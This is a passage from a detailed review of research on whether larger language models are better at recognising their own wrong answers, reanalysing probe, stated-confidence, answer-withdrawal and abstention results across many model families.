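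Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction such as w to the activations while the model answers. If the model's behaviour changes in the expected way, and adding random directions of the same strength has no such effect, the direction probably helps produce the behaviour.

### Predicting right answers at different sizes

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained probes on models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with a separate probe for each layer and dataset. The 16 datasets covered facts, science, common sense, maths and code. The best layers of the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters performed about equally well, and the best layer of the 1-billion-parameter model scored about 1.1 points lower. This measure is accuracy according to the paper's text,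 but precision (the share of answers flagged as wrong that really are wrong) according to the chart's caption. The accuracies listed in the paper for each dataset average 67.4%, 68.0% and 68.7% for the 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter models.

An eightfold increase in size therefore brought little improvement, but the test is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. On GSM8K, the three models' probes were right 44.4%, 68.8% and 57.7% of the time, and swings this large suggest a lot of noise. Reporting only the best layer also favours models with more layers. Probe accuracy is a poor measure for comparing sizes because it depends on how often the model answers correctly. If a small model gets 15% of questions right, a probe that always predicts failure is 85% accurate. Cohen and colleagues compare their probes with a baseline of 50%, which is appropriate only if half of a model's answers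 are right.

The researchers conclude that further training helps more than size does. The Llama averages support this conclusion, at 72.5% for the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and 68.7% for its base version. But instruction tuning made almost no difference to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 (72.0% against 72.3%), and a Mistral model trained to use a special "I don't know" token did slightly worse than the original (67.3% against 68.9%).

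A probe trained on one dataset usually performed close to chance on another, although probes transferred somewhat among the maths datasets and among the factual ones. The probes had apparently detected many signals, each useful for a particular kind of question, rather than one general measure of doubt.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, compared model sizes more cleanly using Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. They gave each model incomplete statements about football players, films, cities and songs, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They counted a fact as known if most of the right tokens were among the model's 500 most likely, and as forgotten if most were in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. They then tested whether a probe could distinguish known facts from forgotten ones before the model completed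 the statement.

| Pythia model | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the more common label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.551 | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.842 | 83.1% | 80.3% | 2.8 points |
| 6.9 billion | 0.857 | 82.7% | 74.6% | 8.1 points |
| 12 billion | 0.846 | 79.4% | 67.4% | 12.0 points |

Probe accuracy did not rise with model size. The gain in the last column rose steadily because larger models knew more of the facts, which made "forgotten" a less successful guess. The paper cites this rise as evidence that larger models develop stronger representations. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mix of labels, jumped between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and then stayed level. In their conclusion, Tamoyan and colleagues similarly describe a minimum size, beyond which there is no proportional improvement.

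The minimum size could be anywhere in a twentyfold range, since no model between the two smallest was tested. The 70-million-parameter model knew only about 18% of the facts even by this lenient standard, and some of those may have been lucky guesses at common words. If so, the model had little knowledge for a probe to detect.

Other families also show a plateau. The AUROC was 0.896 for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and 0.903 with 9 billion. The smaller Gemma had a clearer signal than the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, so something other than size must explain the difference between the families. However, the probes may work partly by detecting the type of question. A release year is more likely than a director's surname to be among a model's top 500 tokens, and the baseline in the table would not show whether a probe relied on this difference.

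A baseline that reads only the text can show how much of a probe's performance comes from cues in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.814 for probes on a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.809 on one with 8 billion. Classifiers that saw only the text reached 0.778 and 0.773. The activations added about 0.036 at both sizes, so doubling the number of parameters made no visible difference to how much signal they held beyond the text.

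*What Am I Missing?* (2026) appears to be an exception. Its probes predict whether a model will solve a problem, and their Brier score improved from 0.157 with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.121 with the 14-billion-parameter one. But the Brier score also improves when a model succeeds more often. A rise in the success rate from 80% to 86% would produce a change of this size even if the probe assigned the same confidence to every problem.

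### Probes that recognise the wording of a prompt

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of size. Among Qwen3 models, average probe accuracy rose from 63% at 0.6 billion parameters to 85% at 14 billion and almost 100% at 30 billion. These probes did not predict whether an answer was right, so their accuracy need not contradict the results on correctness.

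For each of six pairs of sentences, the researchers put one sentence before each question and trained a probe to detect which one the prompt contained. The "perceived risk" pair described the task as either safety-critical or a practice problem with no stakes. The "self-assessed capability" pair described the model as either a mathematical expert or a small model that often made mistakes. The other four pairs concerned whether someone would score the answer, how much effort to make, who the audience was, and whether to be precise or exploratory.

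A program that searched for a few phrases could label all these prompts correctly. The experiment therefore measures how clearly a model's activations preserve an instruction. This could matter for following instructions, but it provides little evidence about whether a model knows when it is wrong. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe for effort was already 100% accurate after the first layer, before the model could have done much work on the question.

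Li and colleagues offer three checks on whether the probes rely on shortcuts. First, probes trained on maths and general-knowledge questions also worked on SimpleQA, with an average accuracy of 81% for the Qwen models. But they put the same framing sentences before the new questions, so a probe that relied on those sentences would transfer too.

They also found that the six probe directions were nearly at right angles to one another, as random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually are. In the smallest model, where the probes worked worst, the absolute cosine between any two directions was at most 0.08, compared with a maximum of 0.25 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

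Steering is the most informative check because it shows that some of the directions affect behaviour. Increasing "self-assessed capability" in the 14-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on maths problems from 25% to 44%. Another of the paper's steering tests used 16 questions, and these percentages match 4 and 7 correct answers out of 16, so the improvement may amount to three questions. Steering along the "audience" direction had almost no effect, even though probes could detect the intended audience nearly perfectly in the larger models, so a probe can read information that does not seem to affect the output.

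The smallest model shows the opposite pattern. A linear probe did no better than chance at detecting whether the model had been told to be precise or exploratory, yet the model gave much more direct answers when told to be precise. The model must have represented the instruction in a form or at a position that the probe could not read. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a small network lacks information.

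The accuracy figures for the largest Qwen, with 235 billion parameters, and for Llama-4-Scout may also come from very small test sets. They are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests about seven test prompts, although the paper gives 400 examples per pair of sentences. The rise in accuracy from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters doesn't depend on those two models.

### Doubts that a larger model could resolve

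An earlier study examined whether a model's activations distinguish epistemic from aleatoric doubt about the next word. The doubt is epistemic if the model doesn't know the one right continuation of "Vänern is the largest lake in", and aleatoric if the text allows many right continuations, as "Vänern is" does.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They selected tokens for which LLaMA 7B had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, about as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely options. They labelled the smaller model's doubt epistemic if LLaMA 65B had an entropy close to zero for the same token, and aleatoric if the larger model was just as unsure. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the smaller model's activations alone.

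The probe's AUROC was 0.93. The smaller model's own entropy gave only 0.54, since the researchers had restricted it to a narrow range. They had also balanced the labels and ensured that the label could not be predicted from the preceding token. Probes trained on Wikipedia transferred reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on text from question-and-answer websites. The smaller model's activations therefore contained information, beyond how unsure it was, about which of its doubts a larger model could resolve.

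The task was easier than practical use because it left out tokens for which the larger model was only moderately confident. With those included, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The labels also depend on the larger model's knowledge. If neither model knows a village councillor's birthday, the smaller model's doubt counts as aleatoric, although a records office could resolve it. The study selected tokens for which the smaller model was unsure, so it doesn't cover confident errors.

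Ahdritz and colleagues also tried to tell, without training a probe, when a model's doubt came from ignorance. They showed the model one of its own likely continuations of a prompt, as if from a separate document, and then repeated the prompt. They expected the model to adopt the hint more readily if its doubt came from ignorance. The method had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 with LLaMA 7B, but only 0.53 or 0.54 with Pythia models of 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The Pythia results were barely better than chance and showed no improvement with size.

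A linear probe on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reached 0.86 on Wikipedia text, with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia as the larger model. This is lower than the result for LLaMA 7B, but the gap doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two families differ in training and each comparison used a different larger model.

### Features for known and unknown names

Some of the best evidence that models use an internal signal of ignorance comes from a model with 2 billion parameters. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features without labels and rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few of them.

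The researchers asked Gemma about players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature for unknown entities was active for "Michael Joordan" and for the film "20 Angry Men", but not for Michael Jordan or "12 Angry Men".

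Steering showed that the instruction-tuned model uses these features. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced how often it declined. Strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The researchers had found the features in the base model, so instruction tuning seems to have taught the model to use an existing signal when declining to answer.

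They also traced part of the mechanism to certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. These heads normally fetch facts about an entity from the position of its name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to the name, which interferes with recall.

The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model may spread the same information over more features, so that changing one of them has less effect, and the weaker results therefore don't necessarily mean that larger models have less self-knowledge. The experiment does show that 2 billion parameters are enough for a signal that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones and affects whether the model answers.

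Recognising a name is only part of knowing whether one can answer a question about it. Tamoyan and colleagues found that 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in their dataset were neither fully known nor fully forgotten by the smaller Gemma 2, so for about half of the names the model also needs information about the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a weaker signal of this sort in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Among questions the model answered, one feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature was active in ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

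### Knowing how many facts to recall

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell how much they have learned about a person. They created between 1,000 and 64,000 fictitious diarists, each with one to eight entries. Every entry was a separate training document that listed up to eight details, such as the time of day. The researchers then asked a model to recall all of a diarist's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, without errors, and nothing else.

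The training data included complete answers for 90% of the diarists to show the models the task. For the test diarists, it contained only the separate entries, so a model had to work out where the list ended. If it stopped too early, it left out items it had learned, and if it continued too long, it invented items.

Prato and colleagues tested OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5 models with 7 million to about 3 billion parameters. The smaller models recalled a seemingly random number of diary entries, and the smaller OPT and Pythia models did the same with the details within each entry. Larger models increasingly stopped at the right place, but the size at which this began depended on the model family and the amount of data. The 7-million-parameter OPT improved as the number of diarists rose to 4,000 and then got worse, while the 125-million-parameter OPT was still improving at 64,000. Flan-T5 models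 with fewer than 783 million parameters did not improve, and the 783-million-parameter model improved only with the largest datasets.

The researchers suggest that small models lack the capacity to develop the necessary circuitry, though they say confirming this needs more work. One of their tests shows that parameter count is not the whole explanation. They trained the same small models on 32,000 diarists, starting from either the published parameters or random ones.

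| Model | Right answers, pretrained | Right answers, random start |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million | 91.9% | 82.2% |
| Pythia, 70 million | 21.6% | 45.5% |
| Flan-T5, 80 million | 13.1% | 12.1% |

Pythia scored more than twice as high without its pretraining, so a network of that size could do considerably better than the pretrained version did. Flan-T5 scored about as well as a model that remembered every entry but picked the number of entries at random, which would be right 12.5% of the time.

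Limited memory probably doesn't explain Flan-T5's failure. When the researchers merged each diarist's entries into one document, every Flan-T5 model was almost perfect, so even the smallest could store the entries and stop at the right point. The models failed only when they had to combine entries they had learned separately. Storing the number of entries also takes little memory. With eight possible counts, each diarist needs 3 bits, or 192,000 bits for 64,000 diarists. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, that is about 1.4% of what even a 7-million-parameter model could store.

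Adding diarists in this experiment gives a model more to memorise but also more practice at the task. The training data contain about 900 complete answers with 1,000 diarists and about 57,600 with 64,000. For the 125-million-parameter OPT, the extra practice helped more than the extra material hurt, so its poorer results on the small datasets came from too little practice, not from a lack of capacity.

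## Stated confidence in small and large language models

Most people who use a language model can't train a probe on its activations, so they have only the text it produces, including any confidence it states. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) was an early Anthropic study of whether larger models judge their own answers better. It covered four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, leaving out smaller models because they did poorly on many of the tests.

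### Judging an answer and predicting success

The researchers measured two kinds of confidence. One, P(True), is the probability a model gives to a particular answer being right. To obtain it, they let the model answer a question, then put both into a new prompt that asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of the reply "True".

P(IK), where IK is short for "I know", is a model's prediction, from the question alone, of its chance of answering correctly. To train a model to make this prediction, the researchers sampled many of its answers to each question and graded them. If 12 of 30 were right, for example, they put the model's chance of success at 40%. They then fine-tuned the model with an extra output that predicted this chance before it wrote an answer.

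Larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and most measures of P(True) also improved with size. Adding worked examples to the prompt mainly improved the calibration of P(True), not its AUROC. Showing a model several of its own answers before asking about one of them noticeably improved its judgement.

These measures are based on a model's probabilities, which can fall along with its accuracy. The improvement in calibration therefore doesn't necessarily come from accuracy rising towards a fixed level of confidence. But the larger models were also more accurate, which can raise AUROC by itself.

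P(IK) carried over only partly to new tasks. After training on trivia questions, a model still tended to give higher values to the arithmetic, programming and story-completion problems it could solve than to those it could not. But the values were poorly calibrated, so a P(IK) of 70% no longer meant a 70% chance of success. P(IK) did rise when the researchers added a relevant document or a useful hint for a maths problem to the prompt.

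Kadavath and colleagues recognised that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for models in general. To check this, they compared two models of similar capability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success slightly better than the other's. This small difference is compatible with Moran and Whiting's later finding that models rely largely on a shared estimate of difficulty.

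The link between size and calibration also appears in newer models. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) calculated confidence from models' probabilities and found that calibration error and Brier scores fell as models got larger in most families. But Gemma 3 was less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma family, so calibration could again be following accuracy.

The trend is less consistent for discrimination. Kapikiran and colleagues applied P(True) to GPT-4.1 and to the 3-billion-parameter Ministral. Using one method for both models avoids comparing the best of nine scores.

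| Test | GPT-4.1, accuracy | Ministral, accuracy | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Ministral, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 65% | 36% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MMLU | 56% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.65 |

GPT-4.1 was far more accurate on all three tests but discriminated better on only one. The two models differ in family and training as well as size, so this result doesn't contradict the trend among Anthropic's four models. But it shows that the trend isn't a reliable guide for choosing between models from different developers.

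### A level of confidence that barely moves

Shen tested eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The study asked each model to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and a whole number for its confidence. The 2,288 questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a test of grade-school science, and produced 25,168 predictions across the eleven models.

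Before running the models, Shen found that the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA always listed the right answer first, so a model that always chose the first option would have got a perfect score. After Shen shuffled the options, that strategy scored 24.8%.

Average confidence was also high at every size, as the medians of 80% to 100% suggest. Shen doesn't report the average, but adding the expected calibration error (ECE) to the accuracy gives an estimate, provided the model was overconfident throughout. The table shows these estimates for the Qwen2.5 models.

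| Parameters | Accuracy, ARC | Average confidence, ARC | AUROC, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | Average confidence, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34% | 83% | 0.522 | 22% | 86% | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 67% | 88% | 0.492 | 43% | 84% | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75% | 98% | 0.554 | 59% | 98% | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 88% | 92% | 0.579 | 69% | 90% | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 92% | 94% | 0.655 | 79% | 91% | 0.629 |

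Average confidence was only about 3 points lower on TruthfulQA, the harder test, than on ARC for both the largest model and the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 13 points lower for the largest model and 24 points lower for the smaller one. The largest model was less overconfident on TruthfulQA because it got more questions right, not because its confidence fell more.

The AUROC figures are better evidence that size matters, because they rise fairly steadily with size within the Qwen family. This pattern does not hold in the other families. On ARC, the AUROC of the three Llama models stayed between 0.531 and 0.538 from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Gemma's was 0.516 with 1 billion parameters, 0.544 with 4 billion and only 0.509 with 12 billion. On TruthfulQA, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma reached 0.640.

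All four models below 2 billion parameters had AUROCs close to 0.5, ranging from 0.477 to 0.531. For three of them this is hard to interpret, because their accuracy was near chance, and if a model is only guessing, no confidence score could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The result for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen is more informative, because the model answered two-thirds of the science questions correctly, far above chance. Its stated confidence still did not help identify which answers were correct.

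Even the largest Qwen's advantage may depend on the wording of the prompt. Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test with a reworded prompt on the smallest Gemma, the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the largest Qwen. Their AUROCs were 0.489, 0.519 and 0.629 with the original prompt, and all between 0.54 and 0.58 with the new one. Shen describes the results as qualitatively unchanged, and discrimination did remain weak. But the gap between the smallest and largest model shrank from 0.14 to at most 0.04, while accuracy changed by no more than four percentage points.

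The study has other limits. It covers only multiple-choice questions, and every model ran in a quantised form, which stores parameters with fewer bits than usual. The largest took up 9 gigabytes, or about 5 bits per parameter. Quantisation could affect small and large models differently, but the study doesn't include the unquantised versions.

### What recalibration can repair

A developer can correct stated confidence after training by fitting a formula to a set of marked answers. Shen used 200 questions from each test for this and compared several formulas. Platt scaling converts a stated confidence c to

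σ(a · logit(c) + b)

Here logit(c) is log(c/(1 − c)), and σ is its inverse, which turns the result back into a probability. The only parameters to fit are a and b.

Platt scaling removed most of the larger models' advantage in calibration. On the science questions, the smallest Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.497 to 0.022, while the largest Qwen's rose slightly from 0.023 to 0.033. The smallest Gemma was right only 25.5% of the time, and its ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.030. Its stated confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.516.

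The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, and any formula g that always rises with c keeps that ranking. If g turns 95% into 40% and 90% into 30%, an answer originally at 95% still ranks above one originally at 90%.

The same reasoning applies to abstention. A user who accepts answers with a recalibrated confidence of at least t accepts exactly the answers whose original confidence was at least g⁻¹(t). Recalibration helps the user choose a sensible threshold, but the possible splits between accepted and rejected answers stay the same. Ranking the answers differently requires information that the stated confidence doesn't contain.

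Temperature scaling can fail even at calibration. It divides logit(c) by a constant, which can move confidence towards 50% but never past it. On TruthfulQA, the smallest Qwen was right 22.4% of the time and always stated more than 50% confidence, so temperature scaling had to leave it at least 27.6 points overconfident. Its calibration error after scaling was 28.3 points. Platt scaling avoids this problem because it also adds a constant, b, to the logit, which can move confidence below 50%.

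A correction fitted to one test may also fail on another. Shen chose confidence thresholds on ARC to keep errors among accepted answers below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. Before recalibration, all five models in this comparison exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The largest Qwen came closest, but its threshold rejected only 0.2% of the questions. It stayed near the limit because it answered 78.5% of TruthfulQA correctly even without filtering.

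Shen also developed a stricter procedure, which approves a threshold only if the marked sample shows with 95% certainty that the error rate will stay below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, it approved thresholds for three of the 22 combinations of model and test. Two were the larger Qwen models on ARC, which already had error rates below 13%. The third was the largest Qwen on TruthfulQA, where using stated confidence to select questions reduced the error rate from 21.5% on all questions to 14.2% on the 43.6% that the model answered. With a limit of 10%, the procedure approved no thresholds.

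### Small and large models with the same accuracy

Shen's results also allow comparisons between models of different sizes but similar accuracy. The table lists every pair of models that scored within 2.5 percentage points of each other on the same test, where the larger model has at least 1.5 times as many parameters. It leaves out models that did no better than guessing.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Accuracy | AUROC, smaller | AUROC, larger |
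|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.0% and 75.8% | 0.554 | 0.538 |
| ARC | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 87.9% and 89.2% | 0.579 | 0.509 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 42.9% and 41.6% | 0.495 | 0.468 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9% and 41.2% | 0.495 | 0.527 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 69.2% and 67.1% | 0.581 | 0.640 |

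The smaller model discriminates better in three of the five pairs. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen does better than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on one test and worse on the other. Each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so even the largest of these differences is only borderline statistically significant.

The pairs therefore show no advantage of size once accuracy is similar, but they are a weak test. Accuracy rises with size within each family, so each pair compares models from two different families, and the smaller model is always a Qwen. If Qwen's training makes stated confidence more informative, that could hide a benefit of size. The models in each pair may also get different questions wrong.

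### More information than the models state

When a model states nearly the same confidence for every answer, its AUROC is limited because ties between right and wrong answers count as half. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and states 95% confidence on 90 of its answers. Even if the other ten answers have lower confidence and are all wrong, its AUROC is only 0.60. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence on more than 90% of answers when simply asked for a percentage.

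The same models' output probabilities distinguish right from wrong answers substantially better than their stated confidence does. In Cacioli's corrected study of four models, log-probabilities had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.85 on TriviaQA. The AUROC was 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whereas the stated confidence of the closely related Llama 3.1 had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52 in Shen's tests. The questions differed, and open-ended trivia may make errors easier to detect, so the type of confidence may not explain the whole gap.

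Still, poor stated confidence is weak evidence that a model of this size lacks the capacity to represent its ignorance. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's activations carry signals in unrelated directions for how likely the model is to be right and how confident it will say it is.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

A model's choice to stand by an answer is another way to measure its confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 items on six tasks, from learning invented categories to judging which of two numbers is larger. On five of the tasks, the model had to say after each answer whether it wanted to keep or withdraw it, and whether it would bet on being right. The main measure is the withdraw delta:

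delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

If a model withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, the delta is 30 percentage points. A model that keeps or withdraws all its answers has a delta of zero.

Cacioli examined the effect of size on one task designed to test how well models monitor their knowledge. The delta on this task fell with size among the Qwen models, rose among the GPT-5.4 models and barely changed among the Gemma models. The averages over all five tasks look different.

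| Model | Delta, monitoring task | Average delta, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 235B | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| Qwen Coder 480B | 11.2 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.4 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Gemma 12B | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 16.7 | 10.9 |

Gemma 1B also had a delta of 18.3 on the monitoring task. On the five-task average, the largest Qwen has the highest delta of its family instead of the lowest, and the larger Gemma does worse than the smaller one. Only GPT-5.4 shows the same direction on both measures, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how many parameters its versions have. The largest Qwen is also specialised in programming, so size isn't the only difference within that family.

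The numbers on a single task are also imprecise. The monitoring task has 90 items, which each model answered once. A model that got 80% right would have 18 wrong answers, and withdrawing one more of those would raise its delta by 5.6 points. At that accuracy, two such answers would account for the difference in delta between GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4.

The delta depends on how readily a model withdraws answers as well as how well it recognises errors. Suppose two models separate right from wrong answers equally well, with the two groups one standard deviation apart. A cautious model might withdraw 50% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones, for a delta of 34 points. A more reluctant model might withdraw 16% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, for a delta of 14. This 20-point difference is about as large as the one between the smallest and largest Qwen on the monitoring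 task. Cacioli acknowledges that the choice to withdraw may reflect response style as much as monitoring.

Some results suggest that training matters more than size here. Two versions of the 80-billion-parameter Qwen had average deltas of 29.5 and 1.5 points. The second, which was trained to reason step by step, was more accurate but kept nearly all its answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 instead withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers on each of the five tasks, even though it was almost always right.

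The paper's statistics don't support its broader claim that the ranking of models by accuracy is largely the reverse of their ranking by withdraw delta. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and average delta is weakly positive, at 0.16. The paper also cites the inverted ranking from Cacioli's study of four smaller models, which Cacioli withdrew in July 2026 after correcting the marking. The deltas don't depend on that study, but the claim that two independent methods agree no longer holds.

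### The studies behind a positive trend

Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that larger models generally have greater metacognitive ability, which is a more favourable finding about size than the withdrawal results. The three studies they cite for this claim measure different things.

One study, by Jack Lindsey, tests whether a model can detect a concept that researchers have inserted into its activations. A model could have this kind of access to its internal states and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. Lindsey also notes that the trend is complicated and depends on how developers train a model after pretraining.

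The other two studies are closer to the question. Park and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, ask a model a question and separately ask whether it knows the answer, then estimate meta-d′ from the replies. Meta-d′ favours models that are better at the task unless it is divided by d′. Guoqing Wang and colleagues (2025) do correct for task performance. They turn multiple-choice questions into choices between two options and calculate a ratio similar to the M-ratio. This makes their study the most relevant of the three to whether size helps beyond its effect on accuracy, although its result applies only to two-option questions.

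The survey also describes results that go against the trend. Sha and colleagues found that in some families of reasoning models, the smallest model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than the larger models did. They suggest that larger models write longer reasoning, which improves their answers but makes those answers harder to assess. They tested the models only on manipulating digits. Advani, by contrast, found that asking reasoning models with fewer than about 7 to 9 billion parameters to reflect on their work could make their answers worse, because they introduced new errors while correcting old ones. This is evidence of a minimum size for useful self-correction, which requires a model to detect a bad answer and also find a better one.

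Liu and colleagues' review of the literature finds that small models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of tasks and large ones mainly on difficult tasks, which matches Shen's results. One would expect this if models of every size state high confidence most of the time, since a large model's accuracy falls well below that level only when the questions are hard.

### Confidence among the most capable models

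In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence and found that the most accurate model did not have the best-calibrated confidence, as measured by the Brier score. If every model stated equally high confidence, the most accurate one would also have the best Brier score. For example, if they all always stated 100%, each model's score would equal its error rate. The models must therefore differ in the confidence they state as well as in how often they are right.

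Several of the models were also reasonably accurate but had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and states calibrated confidence. On a test with four options, for example, guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.19. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 100% would score 0.30, which is worse. The Brier score doesn't show whether the models that did better were less confident specifically when they were wrong or just less confident overall.

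The withdrawal experiment separates these possibilities somewhat better. Cacioli ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 sixth and seventh in accuracy among 19 models. Gemini kept about 97% of its answers and was no more likely to withdraw a wrong answer than a right one, whereas GPT-5.4 was 27.9 percentage points more likely to do so. Accuracy clearly doesn't explain this difference, and we can't attribute it to capacity because the developers don't publish the models' sizes.

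Six questions about invented categories were designed to mislead, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong. Those 17 models kept all six answers and bet on each one, regardless of their size or family.

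## Changing training or numerical precision at a fixed parameter count

If retraining alone makes a network much better at recognising its own errors, its parameter count was not limiting that ability. But many changes in training make a model abstain more often, and a model can decline more questions without getting better at choosing which ones to decline.

### What abstention costs in right answers

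The two are hard to separate in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions and answered about 46% of the rest correctly, while o4-mini declined 1% and answered about 24% of the rest correctly.

OpenAI doesn't disclose either model's parameter count, so the comparison may not hold size fixed. The abstention rate also doesn't show whether the newer model declined the right questions. That depends on how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly, which depends on its accuracy if it had to answer every question.

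| Accuracy if forced to answer everything | Accuracy on the declined questions | Accuracy on the attempted questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 4% | 46% |
| 35% | 25% | 46% |
| 46% | 46% | 46% |

If OpenAI's newer model would get 46% right when forced to answer every question, then it chose which questions to decline no better than at random. This is unlikely, because it would have to know almost twice as much as o4-mini. If it knows about as much as o4-mini, then for every 100 questions it gave up 2 right answers to avoid 50 wrong ones. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that the newer model chooses well what to decline, but it isn't evidence about the effect of size. Training could easily explain the difference, since most leaderboards count only right answers, which rewards guessing.

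### Hallucination rates of current models

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested models on 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. They prompted each model to answer only if it was confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. They also report a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

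A model can have a low hallucination rate because it often declines to answer, even if the answers it gives are no more reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was 26%, while GPT-5's was 81% at its high reasoning setting. But Haiku got only 16% of all questions right, compared with 39% for GPT-5. These figures imply that Haiku got about 22% wrong and GPT-5 about 49%. Leaving out partly correct answers, Haiku was right on 42% of the questions it attempted and GPT-5 on 44%. Haiku declined far more often, but its answers were about as reliable as GPT-5's.

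In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its benchmark. In the new edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score (54) and Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%). The other figures below are calculated from the published scores, accuracy and hallucination rates.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 54 | 46 |
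| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 93% | 76% |

Carbon must tend to decline questions it would get wrong. If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 93% of the whole test right when forced to answer, and no model has come close to that. Google and Anthropic don't publish these models' sizes, so the difference between them can't be linked to capacity.

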